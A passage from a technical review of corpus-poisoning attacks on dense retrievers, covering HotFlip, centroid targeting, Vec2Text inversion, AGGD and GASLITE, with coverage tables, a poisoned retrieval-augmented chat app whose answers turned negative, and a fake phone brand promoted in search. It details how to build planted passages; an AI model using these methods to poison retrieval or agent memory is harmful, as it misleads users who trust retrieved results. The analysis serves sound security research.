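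Zhong and colleagues suggest that changing a single token matters less when the score depends on many vectors. Suppose the best matches for a three-word query score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a total of 2.0. A new token that matches the third word at 0.7 raises the total to 2.4, but one that matches the first word at 0.85 adds nothing, because the passage already has a better match. To rank for a group of queries, the passage needs good matches for most of the words in each query, including the names that differ between queries. A longer passage has room for more matches, which would explain why length helped so much here and not on Contriever-MS, where every token feeds into one vector.

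ColBERT looks resistant compared with Contriever, but not especially so compared with the DPR model trained on Natural Questions. That DPR model's figure was 18.8% with passages a fifth as long, which is close to ColBERT's 20.1% with the longer passages and not far above ColBERT's 11.5% with the shorter ones.

The attack failed against BM25, the word-matching formula. The researchers used the same groups of queries and looked for the passage with the highest BM25 score for each group. The result was a single word repeated, in one case "what" 50 times. BM25 did not retrieve any of 50 such passages for the test queries, nor any of the passages built for Contriever.

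Besides favouring rare words, the formula takes account of how often each word occurs and how long the document is, as Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a page of the same textbook, explains. For a query $q$ and a document $d$ of average length, the score is

$$\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1}$$

where $f_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document, $\mathrm{idf}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, and $k_1$ is a constant, usually between 1.2 and 2. With $k_1=1.2$, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once and 2.15 for a word that occurs 50 times, and it can never exceed 2.2. Suppose that "what" occurs in one passage in 20 and a surname in one in 100,000. With the usual logarithmic weights of about 3.0 and 11.5, the passage with 50 repetitions scores 6.4 on a question about that person. A real passage that mentions the surname once scores 11.5.

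Queries in a group share common words but differ in their rare ones, which BM25 weights most heavily. A 50-token passage has room for very few of the names that people ask about, and a name missing from the passage adds nothing to its BM25 score. With embeddings, a passage can be close to many basketball questions without naming each player.

Still, the 0% comes from a weak attack. In the formula, an eleventh "what" adds very little, while the first use of another common word adds that word's full weight. A mixture should therefore have scored higher than repetition. The spam pages that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described did rank for many queries, but they contained thousands of words. The experiment shows that this method fails on BM25 with short passages, a narrower result than the paper's conclusion that such retrievers are robust to the attack.

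### The cost of carrying a message

The passages in these experiments are strings of unrelated words, so they would clutter search results but not persuade readers of anything. To test a more harmful use, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a nine-word conspiracy claim and optimised only the tokens after it. This reduced coverage on Natural Questions with Contriever from 84.2% to 11.7% for one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten.

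These passages started from the claim and blank placeholders. Starting from placeholders had caused a drop of only 2.3 points for ten passages without a message, so the fixed words must account for most of the loss. They contribute to the embedding regardless of the query's topic, and the remaining tokens have to offset that contribution.

The paper estimates that users would see the message after two or three queries. This fits the result for ten passages, where a user would need 1.7 queries on average to get one in the top 20. With one passage, the user would need between eight and nine. In both cases, the user would also have to read down to the message, which could be in twentieth place. The researchers ran this test only on Contriever. A passage with a fixed opening would presumably reach almost no queries on retrievers where an unrestricted passage reached 1% or fewer.

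### What later researchers took from the paper

Later work still uses the experimental design. *TROPT* (2026), a toolkit for optimising text, makes the same assumptions about what the attacker can do and measures success on held-out queries. *Led to Mislead* (2026) cites the work for passages that many queries can retrieve, and contrasts it with attacks that promote a document for one query. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the token search but kept k-means, after comparing it with other ways of dividing the queries.

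The 84.2% result for a single passage, the transfer to other collections and the test with a fixed message all come from attacks on Contriever. So does the paper's best-known claim, that 50 passages can mislead the retriever on more than 94% of questions about finance or from online forums. The abstract doesn't name the retriever when it makes this claim. Ben-Tov and Sharif found Contriever abnormally easy to attack and warn that it doesn't represent other models. One reason it is so easy to attack is that it ranks passages by dot product.

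The same kind of attack was much less effective against newer retrievers in the experiments of Li and colleagues, though results varied by model and dataset. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, it reached 5.2% of the test queries for Qwen3, 14.8% for Linq and none for GTE, all embedding models built on large language models. On HotpotQA, it reached 11.0% for Qwen3, 43.8% for Linq and again none for GTE. The low figures also depend on the 2023 style of search, which tries one token at a time, so a better search might find passages that these retrievers do return.

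## 2024 to early 2025: replacing a group of queries with its average vector

In the 2023 attack, Zhong and colleagues compared every candidate passage with a batch of 64 queries, drawn from a group that could contain thousands. In 2024 and early 2025, several teams showed that an attacker can replace the group with its centroid, the average of its query vectors. The search then has a single fixed target, as it does in an attack on one query. However, a passage can be very close to the centroid and still not be retrieved for many of the queries in the group.

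### From a count to one dot product

For a single passage $a$, the attacker's real aim is to maximise coverage:

$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(q,a)>\epsilon_{q,k}\big]$$

But the attacker usually doesn't know the thresholds, and the count gives no useful gradient, because most word swaps don't move any query across its threshold. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore drop the thresholds and maximise the sum of the similarities instead:

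$$\max_a\ \sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(a)$$

Every term in this sum contains the same passage embedding, which can move outside the sum. Dividing by the number of queries, which doesn't change which passage is best, gives

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(a)=c^{\top}E_P(a),\qquad c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)$$

where $c$ is the centroid. Suppose two queries have the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and a passage has the embedding $(0.8,0.6)$. The passage scores 0.80 on the first query and 0.96 on the second, an average of 0.88. The centroid is $(0.8,0.4)$, and its dot product with the passage is $0.64+0.24$, which is also 0.88.

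*Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues, 2024) had already used this identity, starting from the average similarity in the 2023 attack. Because the identity is exact, an attacker maximising average similarity loses nothing by using the centroid. The loss comes from the earlier step of replacing the count with summed similarity.

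For a retriever that ranks by cosine similarity, the attacker has to scale every query embedding to length 1 before averaging. Otherwise longer vectors would count for more in the average, although a query vector's length has no effect on the ranking. Averaging doesn't work for ColBERT, where each word of a query is matched to the most similar word in the passage, because an average of the queries would not produce the same matches.

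Ben-Tov and Sharif checked how well average similarity tracks coverage. They built single passages, each targeting queries on one subject, such as Harry Potter. Throughout the search, they measured the passage's similarity to the centroid and the share of held-out queries for which it reached the top 10. The two figures were strongly correlated, which supports using the centroid in place of the individual queries when they share a subject. But they took these measurements only as the search moved a passage towards the centroid, so the correlation doesn't show whether a passage elsewhere would have covered more queries.

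### What the shortcut saves

Each step of the 2023 search scored 100 versions of the passage against a batch of 64 queries, for a total of 6,400 comparisons. With ten passages on Natural Questions, a group averaged about 13,300 queries, so a batch was less than 0.5% of it. Scoring the 100 versions against the whole group would have taken 1.33 million comparisons per step. Scoring them against the group's average vector, or centroid, takes 100 comparisons, however many queries the group contains.

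Scoring against the centroid also removes an element of chance, because the score always reflects the whole group. A search that scores swaps on only 64 queries can keep a swap that raises the average for those queries but lowers it for the other 13,000.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) made this change to the 2023 attack in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, cutting the time per passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes. At that rate, fifty passages, the number in most of the 2023 results, would take about half a day on one processor instead of more than eight days. They also ran the attack on full corpora and found that success with a single passage varied greatly between runs.

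A faster search for the same target doesn't by itself produce a better passage, but the attacker can use the time saved to search longer or build more passages.

### Choosing which words to try

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, kept the batches of queries but changed which swaps the search tries. For a 30-token passage, their method, AGGD, and the HotFlip search they compared it with both test 150 candidates per step. HotFlip picks one position at random and tests the 150 replacements with the highest predicted gain there, while AGGD tests the five most promising replacements at each of the 30 positions.

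Su and colleagues made this change for two reasons. First, the gradient's top-ranked swap was the best one only 9% of the time, but the best swap was among its top ten 58% of the time, so a candidate ranked 100th at one position is seldom worth testing. Second, if no replacement at a position helps, HotFlip may pick that position again and repeat the same tests, whereas AGGD moves on to the sixth to tenth choices at every position. In attacks on Contriever, the best candidate from either method was in AGGD's set more than 85% of the time and in HotFlip's less than 13%.

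They then injected one passage and measured its top-20 coverage on the Natural Questions test queries. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over four runs, in percentage points.

| Retriever | AGGD | HotFlip | Random replacements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 92.5% (2.7) | 91.1% (0.9) | 80.2% (0.9) |
| ANCE | 80.9% (4.8) | 65.7% (2.5) | 31.0% (4.3) |
| Contriever-MS | 63.5% (8.7) | 58.4% (4.5) | 32.5% (2.6) |
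| DPR, trained on several collections | 6.9% (1.7) | 5.4% (0.4) | 3.7% (0.9) |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 2.2% (1.0) | 2.0% (0.3) | 1.7% (0.1) |

ANCE is the only retriever on which AGGD's lead over HotFlip is large compared with the variation between runs. That lead was about as large on MS MARCO, where AGGD reached 93.6% and HotFlip 76.2%. Even random replacements are nearly enough on Contriever, which is more evidence that this retriever is unusually easy to attack.

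Most of these percentages are far above the 2023 results for one passage, which were 1.0% on ANCE and 0.5% on Contriever-MS. The main reason is probably that Su and colleagues tested on only 10,000 passages drawn at random from each collection. The 20th-best passage in such a sample would rank around 5,400th in the full Natural Questions corpus, so the injected passage has a much lower threshold to beat. The table is useful for comparing search methods, but its percentages don't estimate coverage in a full corpus.

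AGGD's advantage didn't always carry over to new collections either. When passages built from Natural Questions for Contriever were tested on five other collections, HotFlip's had higher coverage than AGGD's on four, though some standard deviations were as large as 16 points. For ANCE, AGGD's passages did better on all five.

Su and colleagues also found that longer passages generally did better once the search had stopped finding improvements. This supports the explanation that the search in the 2023 experiments made too few tries per position in the longer passages.

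AGGD improves the choice of swaps and the centroid reduces the compute needed to score them, so an attacker can combine the two. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack combines the centroid with a different method for improving the choice of swaps.

### How similar one passage can be to a whole group

When every embedding has length 1, the average similarity between a passage and $n$ queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q_i,a)=\|c\|\cos(c,a)$$

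where $\|c\|$ is the length of the centroid. The cosine on the right is 1 at most, when the passage points in exactly the same direction as the centroid. No passage can therefore have an average similarity above $\|c\|$, however good the search.

With one query, the centroid is the query itself and the limit is 1. With two queries 60 degrees apart, the limit is 0.87, because the best passage lies 30 degrees from each. For larger groups, the length depends on how similar the queries are to one another:

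$$\|c\|^2=\frac{1}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\bar\rho$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average cosine between two different queries in the group. The centroid of 1,000 queries has a length of about 0.71 if $\bar\rho$ is 0.5 and about 0.89 if it is 0.8. Adding more queries of the same kind barely changes these lengths, so a large group of queries on a narrow subject can be an easier target than a small group of unrelated queries.

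An attacker who targets one known query also has a good starting point in the query's own text, whose embedding is usually close to the target. When the target is the average embedding of 13,000 questions, the attacker has no ready-made text with that embedding, and one may not exist.

The limit doesn't apply to retrievers that rank by dot product, where a longer vector also raises the score. Zhuang and colleagues write that similarity is highest when the passage's embedding equals the centroid, which is true for the cosine retriever in their experiments but not for a dot product. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore had to choose a vector length when they simulated a passage exactly at the centroid for dot-product retrievers. They used the 99th percentile of real passages' vector lengths, and note that actual attack passages can have even longer vectors.

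### A query that pulls the centroid away

Vectors in a plane illustrate the difference between average similarity and coverage. If every query has a cosine threshold of 0.90, a passage covers a query when the angle between their vectors is less than about 26 degrees.

If three query vectors point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, their average points at 20 degrees. A passage vector in that direction covers all three queries, with cosine similarities of 0.94, 1 and 0.94.

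If the attacker adds a fourth query at 120 degrees, the centroid moves to 40 degrees. The table compares a passage that stays at 20 degrees with one that moves with the centroid.

| Query | Cosine with a passage at 20° | Cosine with a passage at 40° |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0° | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 20° | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 40° | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 120° | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Queries covered | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

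The passage at 40 degrees has the highest possible average similarity, but it covers fewer queries than the passage at 20 degrees. Moving from 20 to 40 degrees raises the cosine with the distant query by 0.35, which still leaves it far below the threshold. The cosine with the query at 0 degrees falls by only 0.17, but this takes it below the threshold. The average counts every increase in similarity equally, whether or not it gets the passage retrieved. It also increases with the rise from 0.94 to 1.00 on the query at 40 degrees, which the passage at 20 degrees already covered.

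Any direction between about 14 and 26 degrees would cover the first three queries. A search that aimed for the centroid at 40 degrees but stopped at 25 would therefore do better than one that reached it. Ben-Tov and Sharif similarly note that their attack may by chance end at a better solution than the one it aims for.

The damage here comes from one query that doesn't belong with the others. If the attacker could inject a second passage, the obvious remedy would be to use it for that query. With a single passage, it would be better to leave the query out of the centroid. Deciding which queries to leave out or separate is harder in practice because each query has its own unknown threshold.

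Average similarity is therefore only a proxy for coverage, and it is most reliable when the queries lie close together. Researchers were still using it in 2026. The search attack in the toolkit *TROPT* maximises the cosine similarity between each passage and the average embedding of the target queries.

### Turning the centroid back into text

Once the target is a single vector, an attacker can also try to compute a text from it directly, instead of searching word by word. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced Vec2Text, a method that reconstructs a text from its embedding. One network drafts a text from the embedding. A second network receives the target embedding, the draft and the draft's embedding, and writes a corrected version. The software embeds the new version and repeats the correction many times. Vec2Text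 recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. The researchers presented this as a privacy risk, since anyone who obtained a company's stored embeddings could read much of the original text.

Zhuang and colleagues gave Vec2Text the centroid of a group of queries instead of the embedding of a real text. They attacked GTR-base, an openly available retriever that ranks by cosine similarity. They used k-means to sort the Natural Questions training queries into 10, 100 or 1,000 groups and generated one passage for each group. For comparison, they ran HotFlip on the ten groups. They also put the centroid vectors directly into the index to see what a perfect inversion would achieve, which an attacker who can only post documents could not do. The table gives coverage on the test queries.

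| Items injected | Form | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | HotFlip passages | 0.6% | 1.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | Vec2Text passages | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 10 | Bare centroids | 20.6% | 30.4% | 57.5% |
| 100 | Vec2Text passages | 6.1% | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| 100 | Bare centroids | 49.3% | 62.0% | 86.8% |
| 1,000 | Vec2Text passages | 26.8% | 33.5% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 | Bare centroids | 77.9% | 87.3% | 98.0% |

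With Vec2Text, 1,000 passages reached the top 20 for only slightly more queries than ten centroids used directly as vectors. Finding the right vectors was easy, and almost all of the difficulty was in finding text whose embeddings were close to them.

For one centroid, Zhuang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.96 with the HotFlip passage, a string of unrelated word fragments, and 0.85 with the Vec2Text passage, which read like a slightly garbled question about a television series. By the formula for average similarity, these passages were 4% and 15% below the best possible average. If the other HotFlip passages were about as close, a 4% loss in average similarity was enough to cut top-20 coverage from 30.4% to 1.5%. Many queries must then have thresholds just below the score of the centroid itself, so small improvements in the search can produce large gains in coverage.

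Vec2Text probably missed by more because it was trained on the embeddings of real texts, and the average of many question embeddings may be unlike any of those. GTR-base was also a favourable target because its embeddings are relatively easy to invert. Zhuang and colleagues recovered 75.2% of passages exactly from them, but only 31.9% from the embeddings of a DPR model they trained themselves. They did not test poisoning on a retriever that is harder to invert.

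The advantage of Vec2Text is its speed. It produced a passage in 5 seconds, while HotFlip took about 2 hours on the same type of processor, so HotFlip was not run with 100 or 1,000 groups. But Vec2Text first had to be trained for the retriever under attack, which took about five days. In that time, HotFlip could make 60 passages at 2 hours each, or 480 at the 15 minutes each that Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas later reported, if the hardware was comparable. Vec2Text therefore saves time only for someone who wants hundreds of passages or plans to attack the same retriever repeatedly.

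Vec2Text also works without the retriever's weights. The attacker only has to submit texts and receive their embeddings, a service many companies sell. The attacker needs this access to create the training data and again at every round of correction, and Zhuang and colleagues used 50 rounds per passage. Their follow-up paper from October 2024, *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?*, concludes that the threat can be serious under certain conditions. The results on GTR-base suggest that a large budget is one of them.

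In their first paper, they also proposed a defence against embedding theft, in which the provider multiplies all of a customer's embeddings by a secret number. This keeps rankings the same, and Vec2Text could no longer recover any passage exactly. They tested the defence only on the recovery of stolen text, and it should do little against poisoning. An attacker with their own account could train Vec2Text on the scaled embeddings they receive and invert a centroid scaled the same way. The resulting text would be just as close to the target queries, because scaling every embedding by the same number doesn't change which texts are similar.

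Zhuang and colleagues call the coverage of the centroids themselves an upper bound for both attacks. This isn't strictly true, because a passage away from the centroid can cover more queries, as in the example with four queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the same kind of simulation but treated the result as a strong reference point. When the queries shared a subject, their search produced real text that achieved most of the simulated coverage.

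## 2025: how coverage depends on the queries and the retriever

The number of queries that retrieve a passage near the centroid depends on how similar the queries are and on the retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif, at Tel Aviv University, varied both when testing their attack, GASLITE, which they released as a preprint in December 2024 and published at a computer security conference in October 2025. They tested it on nine retrievers, whereas the best-known results of 2023 came from only one, Contriever.

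### What GASLITE adds to HotFlip

A GASLITE passage starts with a fixed message of the attacker's choice, followed by 100 tokens that the search can change. GPT-2, a small language model, writes the initial text for these tokens as a continuation of the message. The search then runs for 100 rounds, targeting the centroid of the sample queries.

In each round, the search makes 50 copies of the text, changes one random token in each, and averages their gradients. It picks 20 positions at random and, at each one in turn, uses the averaged gradient to shortlist 128 replacement tokens. It discards any version that would turn into different tokens once posted as text, runs the retriever on the rest, and keeps the best as the starting text for the next position.

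HotFlip's estimate comes from the gradient at a single text and can be inaccurate for texts a few tokens away. Averaging over 50 neighbours should be more reliable, but it takes 50 gradient calculations. GASLITE uses each average for as many as 20 swaps, whereas the 2023 search calculated a new gradient for each swap. A full run tests at most 256,000 versions of the passage, about half as many as in 2023, and takes just under an hour on one graphics card.

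Ben-Tov and Sharif removed these features in turn. For each variant, they built a single passage for the Harry Potter queries on E5, repeated this five times, and measured coverage on the queries they had used to build the passages.

| Version of the search | Cosine with the centroid | Top-10 coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% |
| Only one swap per round | 0.973 | 80.7% |
| No check that the tokens survive as text | 0.971 | 74.4% |
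| No averaging of gradients | 0.966 | 71.2% |
| No averaging, and separate queries instead of the centroid | 0.822 | 7.2% |

Without averaging, the cosine falls by only 0.009, but coverage falls by 13 points. Many queries must have thresholds just below the score the full search reaches, as in the experiments of Zhuang and colleagues. The gap in the last row mostly reflects speed, because average similarity to the queries and similarity to their centroid are highest for the same passage. The code was also tuned for the centroid, which probably exaggerates the gap.

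In *TROPT*, the same two researchers gave 14 search methods equal computing on eight subjects and four retrievers. PAL, MAC and GCG had the best average ranks, ahead of GASLITE. They belong to a family of methods that other groups had developed to make chatbots ignore their safety training. GASLITE ran with fewer gradients and fewer swaps per round than in its original experiments, so the comparison may understate its performance. Even so, an attacker with a better search could exceed the coverage figures below.

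### One known query

At the easiest of the three knowledge levels, the attacker knows the exact query. Ben-Tov and Sharif built one passage for each of 50 queries, and on all nine retrievers every passage ranked first for its query. The message alone never reached the top 10, but with a copy of the query added after it, it did for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever.

On E5, the message with a copied query had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the query, while the optimised passages averaged 0.97. The message pulls the embedding away from the query, and optimised tokens can compensate for this better than a copied query. Optimisation was unnecessary on one newer retriever, Qwen3-Embedding, where copying the query put the passage first for 98% of queries, compared with 96% for GASLITE.

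An attacker who knows the query doesn't need gradients. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) started from a string of punctuation marks, changed one character at a time and kept each change that raised the similarity to the query, while banning the query's own words. In 28 of 35 combinations of retriever and collection, these meaningless strings had a median rank of 1 after 50,000 attempts per query. The collections had at most 57,600 documents, so the thresholds were probably lower than in MS MARCO. ColBERTv2, a later version of the retriever that keeps a vector for every token, resisted the attack better, with the best relevant passage outscoring the string on average in five of seven collections.

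### Unseen queries about one subject

Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the second level the most realistic, because someone who promotes a claim usually wants people interested in that subject to see it. They chose eight subjects from the MS MARCO queries, each with 116 to 494 queries: Harry Potter, the iPhone, vaccines, sandwiches, flowers, mortgages, Boston and golf. The attacker received half of each subject's queries and used k-means to sort them into one group per passage. Each passage opened with a negative statement about the subject.

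Of the nine retrievers, Arctic is a model from the company Snowflake, GTR-base is the one that Zhuang and colleagues attacked, and two are versions of a model called MPNet, one for cosine similarity and one for the dot product. The table gives top-10 coverage of the held-out queries, measured in the full corpus of 8.8 million passages and averaged over the eight subjects.

| Retriever | Similarity | 1 passage | 10 passages |
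|---|---|---:|---:|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| GTR-base | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% |
| MPNet, cosine version | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% |

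Ten passages covered more than half of the queries on six of the nine retrievers, at a poisoning rate of about 0.0001%. Coverage averaged 64% across all nine. With the same number of passages, the 2023 attack averaged 16%, and passages stuffed with copies of the sample queries averaged about 1%. Copying works for a single query but fails for a whole subject, because a passage full of different questions isn't close enough to any of them.

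Ten passages is a generous budget because each subject has few queries. With 58 held-out queries about sandwiches, the attacker has about one passage for every six queries. The single-passage column is a harder test of universality, and the two Contriever models' results there differ clearly from those of the other retrievers.

Some held-out queries also resemble ones the attacker had. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore repeated the measurement on the 30% of held-out queries least similar to any in the attacker's half. Coverage fell from 64% to 57% for queries about the iPhone and from 72% to 59% for queries about mortgages, so most of the attack's success does not depend on near-duplicates.

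Including a fixed message reduced coverage less than it had in 2023, when a single passage lost most of its coverage on Contriever. In a test on E5 with three subjects, GASLITE passages that opened with a message covered 52.6% of the queries they were built for, and passages without one covered 58.7%. This six-point difference is small compared with the variation across subjects and runs, which had a standard deviation of 18 points. The large loss in 2023 was probably due largely to the weaker search used then.

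Newer embedding models were not clearly safer. With ten passages, average coverage was 53.5% on GTE-ModernBERT, 43.0% on the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model and 20.3% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella. GTE-ModernBERT is a different model from the GTE that Li and colleagues could not poison at all. Stella resisted the attack better than any of the nine older retrievers, but Ben-Tov and Sharif had not adapted their search to models of its size and expect that doing so would raise its coverage. In *TROPT* they repeated the Harry Potter attack on E5 and on OpenAI's closed model text-embedding-3-small, and ten passages covered 72% to 76% of the held-out queries.

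Larger retrievers may be harder to attack. When Li and colleagues used the older search to attack three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding with 50 passages, coverage on HotpotQA was 25.1% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 11.0% for the largest (8 billion). On Natural Questions, however, the middle-sized model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest.

### A chat application and a phone brand

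Two case studies tested one-subject attacks in conditions closer to real use. In the first, Ben-Tov and Sharif set up OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that answers from a user's documents, and loaded the seven Harry Potter books into it. The application used MiniLM as its default retriever and passed the top three passages to a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Ben-Tov and Sharif reused the ten passages they had built from web queries and scattered them through the first book. The application cut the books into chunks by its own rules, so an injected passage often ended up in a chunk with some of the surrounding story.

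They asked 20 questions about how the books portray Harry. At least one injected passage was among the three results for 13 of them (65%), and seven answers (35%) were negative about him. When they inserted only the message, without the optimised tokens, the application retrieved it for one question and no answer was negative.

The result is notable because the attack had been built for other queries and another corpus, and because MiniLM was among the harder retrievers to attack on MS MARCO. But seven books make a small corpus with few competing passages. The questions were also close to the message, which described Harry as self-absorbed, and one question asked whether he was egotistic. Twenty questions are too few for a precise rate. In nearly half of the successful retrievals, the language model's answer did not reflect the negative view.

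The second case study added competing passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model write queries that someone choosing a new phone might ask, along with 200 passages promoting existing brands, some of which answered such queries directly. They added these passages and real advertising copy to MS MARCO, then tried to promote a brand that did not exist. On E5, ten plain copies of its advertisement reached the top 10 for none of the held-out queries, while ten optimised versions reached it for 76.2%.

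For comparison, about 115,000 passages in the corpus mention the iPhone or its maker, and results mentioning them appeared for 75.0% of the queries, down from 77.5% before the attack. The other established brands also lost little, with Google's Pixel falling from 68.8% to 65.0%. However, one language model wrote all the queries, so they are probably more alike than real shoppers' queries. That would make it easier for passages built from one half of the queries to be retrieved for the held-out half.

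### Unseen queries about everything

At the third level, the attacker wants the injected passages to be retrieved for any query. Ben-Tov and Sharif drew 25,000 queries from the MS MARCO training set, built 100 passages from them and tested these on the roughly 7,000 evaluation queries. They also placed the exact centroids of the 100 query groups in the index as bare vectors, as Zhuang and colleagues had done. They call this simulation the perfect attack. Both columns show top-10 coverage.

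| Retriever | 100 GASLITE passages | 100 bare centroids |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| ANCE | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| E5 | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the middle column as 5% to 20% for most models, but only four of the nine fall in that range. The Contrievers are far above it and three others are below it. The 2023 attack reached no more than about 5% on any of the nine.

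On MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet, the two hardest retrievers to attack, 100 universal passages reached only about 66 and 35 queries, respectively. An attacker who knew 100 of the queries in advance could have reached all 100 with one passage for each, because GASLITE never failed on a known query.

In 2023, a few dozen passages seemed able to cover queries on almost anything. In these results, that is still true of Contriever. On most retrievers, however, a few passages can cover many of the queries on one subject but not queries on all subjects at once. For the median of the nine retrievers, ten passages cover 61.0% of the queries on one subject, while 100 passages cover 9.5% of queries in general.

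Coverage also depends on the corpus and its queries. With the same budget on Natural Questions, GASLITE covered 45.4% of the queries on E5 and 41.3% on ANCE, but still only 3.7% on MiniLM. Passages built from general queries also worked in other collections, and worked better in those devoted to one field, such as finance or science. This only partly matches the earlier transfer results of Zhong and colleagues, in which a collection of scientific papers was among those with the lowest coverage.

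### Separating the search from the geometry

Comparing the text with the bare centroids helps to explain why an attack falls short. If the centroids reach many more queries than the text does, the difficulty is in finding text that matches them, and a better search could close the gap. If the centroids also reach few queries, even text that matched them exactly would achieve little, and the attacker needs more passages or better targets.

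Arctic is the clearest case of the first kind. In its embedding space, 100 centroid vectors could cover 81.1% of all queries, but the text GASLITE found covered less than a quarter of that share. A stronger search could make Arctic, and to a lesser extent E5, look much more vulnerable. MiniLM is a case of the second kind, since even text that matched its 100 centroids exactly would cover only 1.3% of queries.

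Ben-Tov and Sharif describe GASLITE's performance against this simulation as near-ideal, which is fair for the one-subject attacks but not for queries in general.

The simulation also provides a quick estimate of coverage for large numbers of passages. Generating 1,000 passages, at just under an hour each, would occupy a graphics card for more than a month, whereas the simulation only has to embed the queries and cluster them. In the simulation, coverage was still rising at 1,000 passages, which is only about 0.01% of MS MARCO. But the estimate assumes that the search always reaches its target. On Arctic, the estimated coverage at 100 passages is already more than four times what the actual passages achieved.

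As with the centroids of Zhuang and colleagues, the result is not a strict upper limit. Dividing the queries differently, for example, could produce better targets.

### Why retrievers differ

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that coverage tended to be high when the retriever used the dot product, when its embeddings were crowded into a narrow part of the space, and when the target queries were similar to one another. They present these as correlations and leave the causes to later work.

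On Contriever, the attack relied heavily on the dot product giving higher scores to longer vectors. For a single known query, the average score was 3.45, compared with 1.41 for a copied query. Such an increase would be impossible with cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1. The researchers came closest to testing whether vector length caused the attack's success when they penalised long vectors in an attack on Contriever-MS. Success dropped sharply once the vectors were roughly as long as the longest real ones.

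Not every dot-product retriever allows such long vectors. On ANCE, the optimised passages scored 719 on average, compared with 698 for the bare message. ANCE ends with a normalisation step that keeps embeddings at a similar length, which probably explains why these scores are so close. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why the attack lengthened vectors so much on Contriever but so little on the dot-product version of MPNet.

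With ten passages on one subject, the four dot-product retrievers average 79% and the five cosine retrievers 52%. Without the two Contrievers, the dot-product average is 58%, so most of the difference comes from one model family. The two versions of MPNet are a closer comparison, with 55.6% for the dot-product version and 26.5% for the cosine version, but their training also differed.

Contriever is also the only one of the nine retrievers that was not trained on MS MARCO, and its ranking quality there is about half that of the others. Poor ranking alone can't explain its vulnerability, because Contriever-MS ranks as well as the rest and is almost as easy to attack.

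Cosine similarity ignores the length of the embeddings, so the difference among the cosine retrievers must come from the embeddings' directions. Some models are anisotropic, meaning that even unrelated texts have embeddings that point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between the attacker's message and an unrelated query was 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM.

A cone doesn't help the attacker just by raising every score, because the thresholds rise as well. It helps because the middle of the cone is closer to all the texts than they are to one another. By the formula for the length of a centroid, a passage exactly at the centroid of a large group of queries has an average cosine with them of

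$$\|c\|\approx\sqrt{\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is again the average cosine between two queries. If $\bar\rho$ is 0.70, the passage averages 0.84. If $\bar\rho$ is 0.04, it averages 0.20.

The scores of copied queries roughly indicate how high a passage must score to reach the top 10. On E5, copied queries averaged 0.88 and reached the top 10 for 59% of queries, so a passage at 0.84 would be only slightly too low for many. On MiniLM, they averaged 0.62 and reached the top 10 for only a third, so a passage at 0.20 would be far too low. To cover queries on MiniLM, the attacker has to choose smaller groups of much more similar queries. Queries on one subject are also more alike, which is why they are easier to cover than queries on all subjects with any of these retrievers.

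Arctic is an exception. It was the easiest cosine retriever to attack, even though its average cosine between the message and an unrelated query was 0.17, well below that of E5 or GTR-base (0.40). With only five cosine retrievers, this leaves the strength of the relationship in doubt.

*MemPoison* (2026), which studied texts planted in the stored memories of AI agents, also found that models with more crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack. Another later study, by Li and colleagues, found a similar pattern when it compared seven retrievers, leaving out Contriever because of its long vectors. On MS MARCO, the average cosine between embeddings had a correlation of 0.91 with coverage, but they report no comparable result for poisoning on their other two collections.

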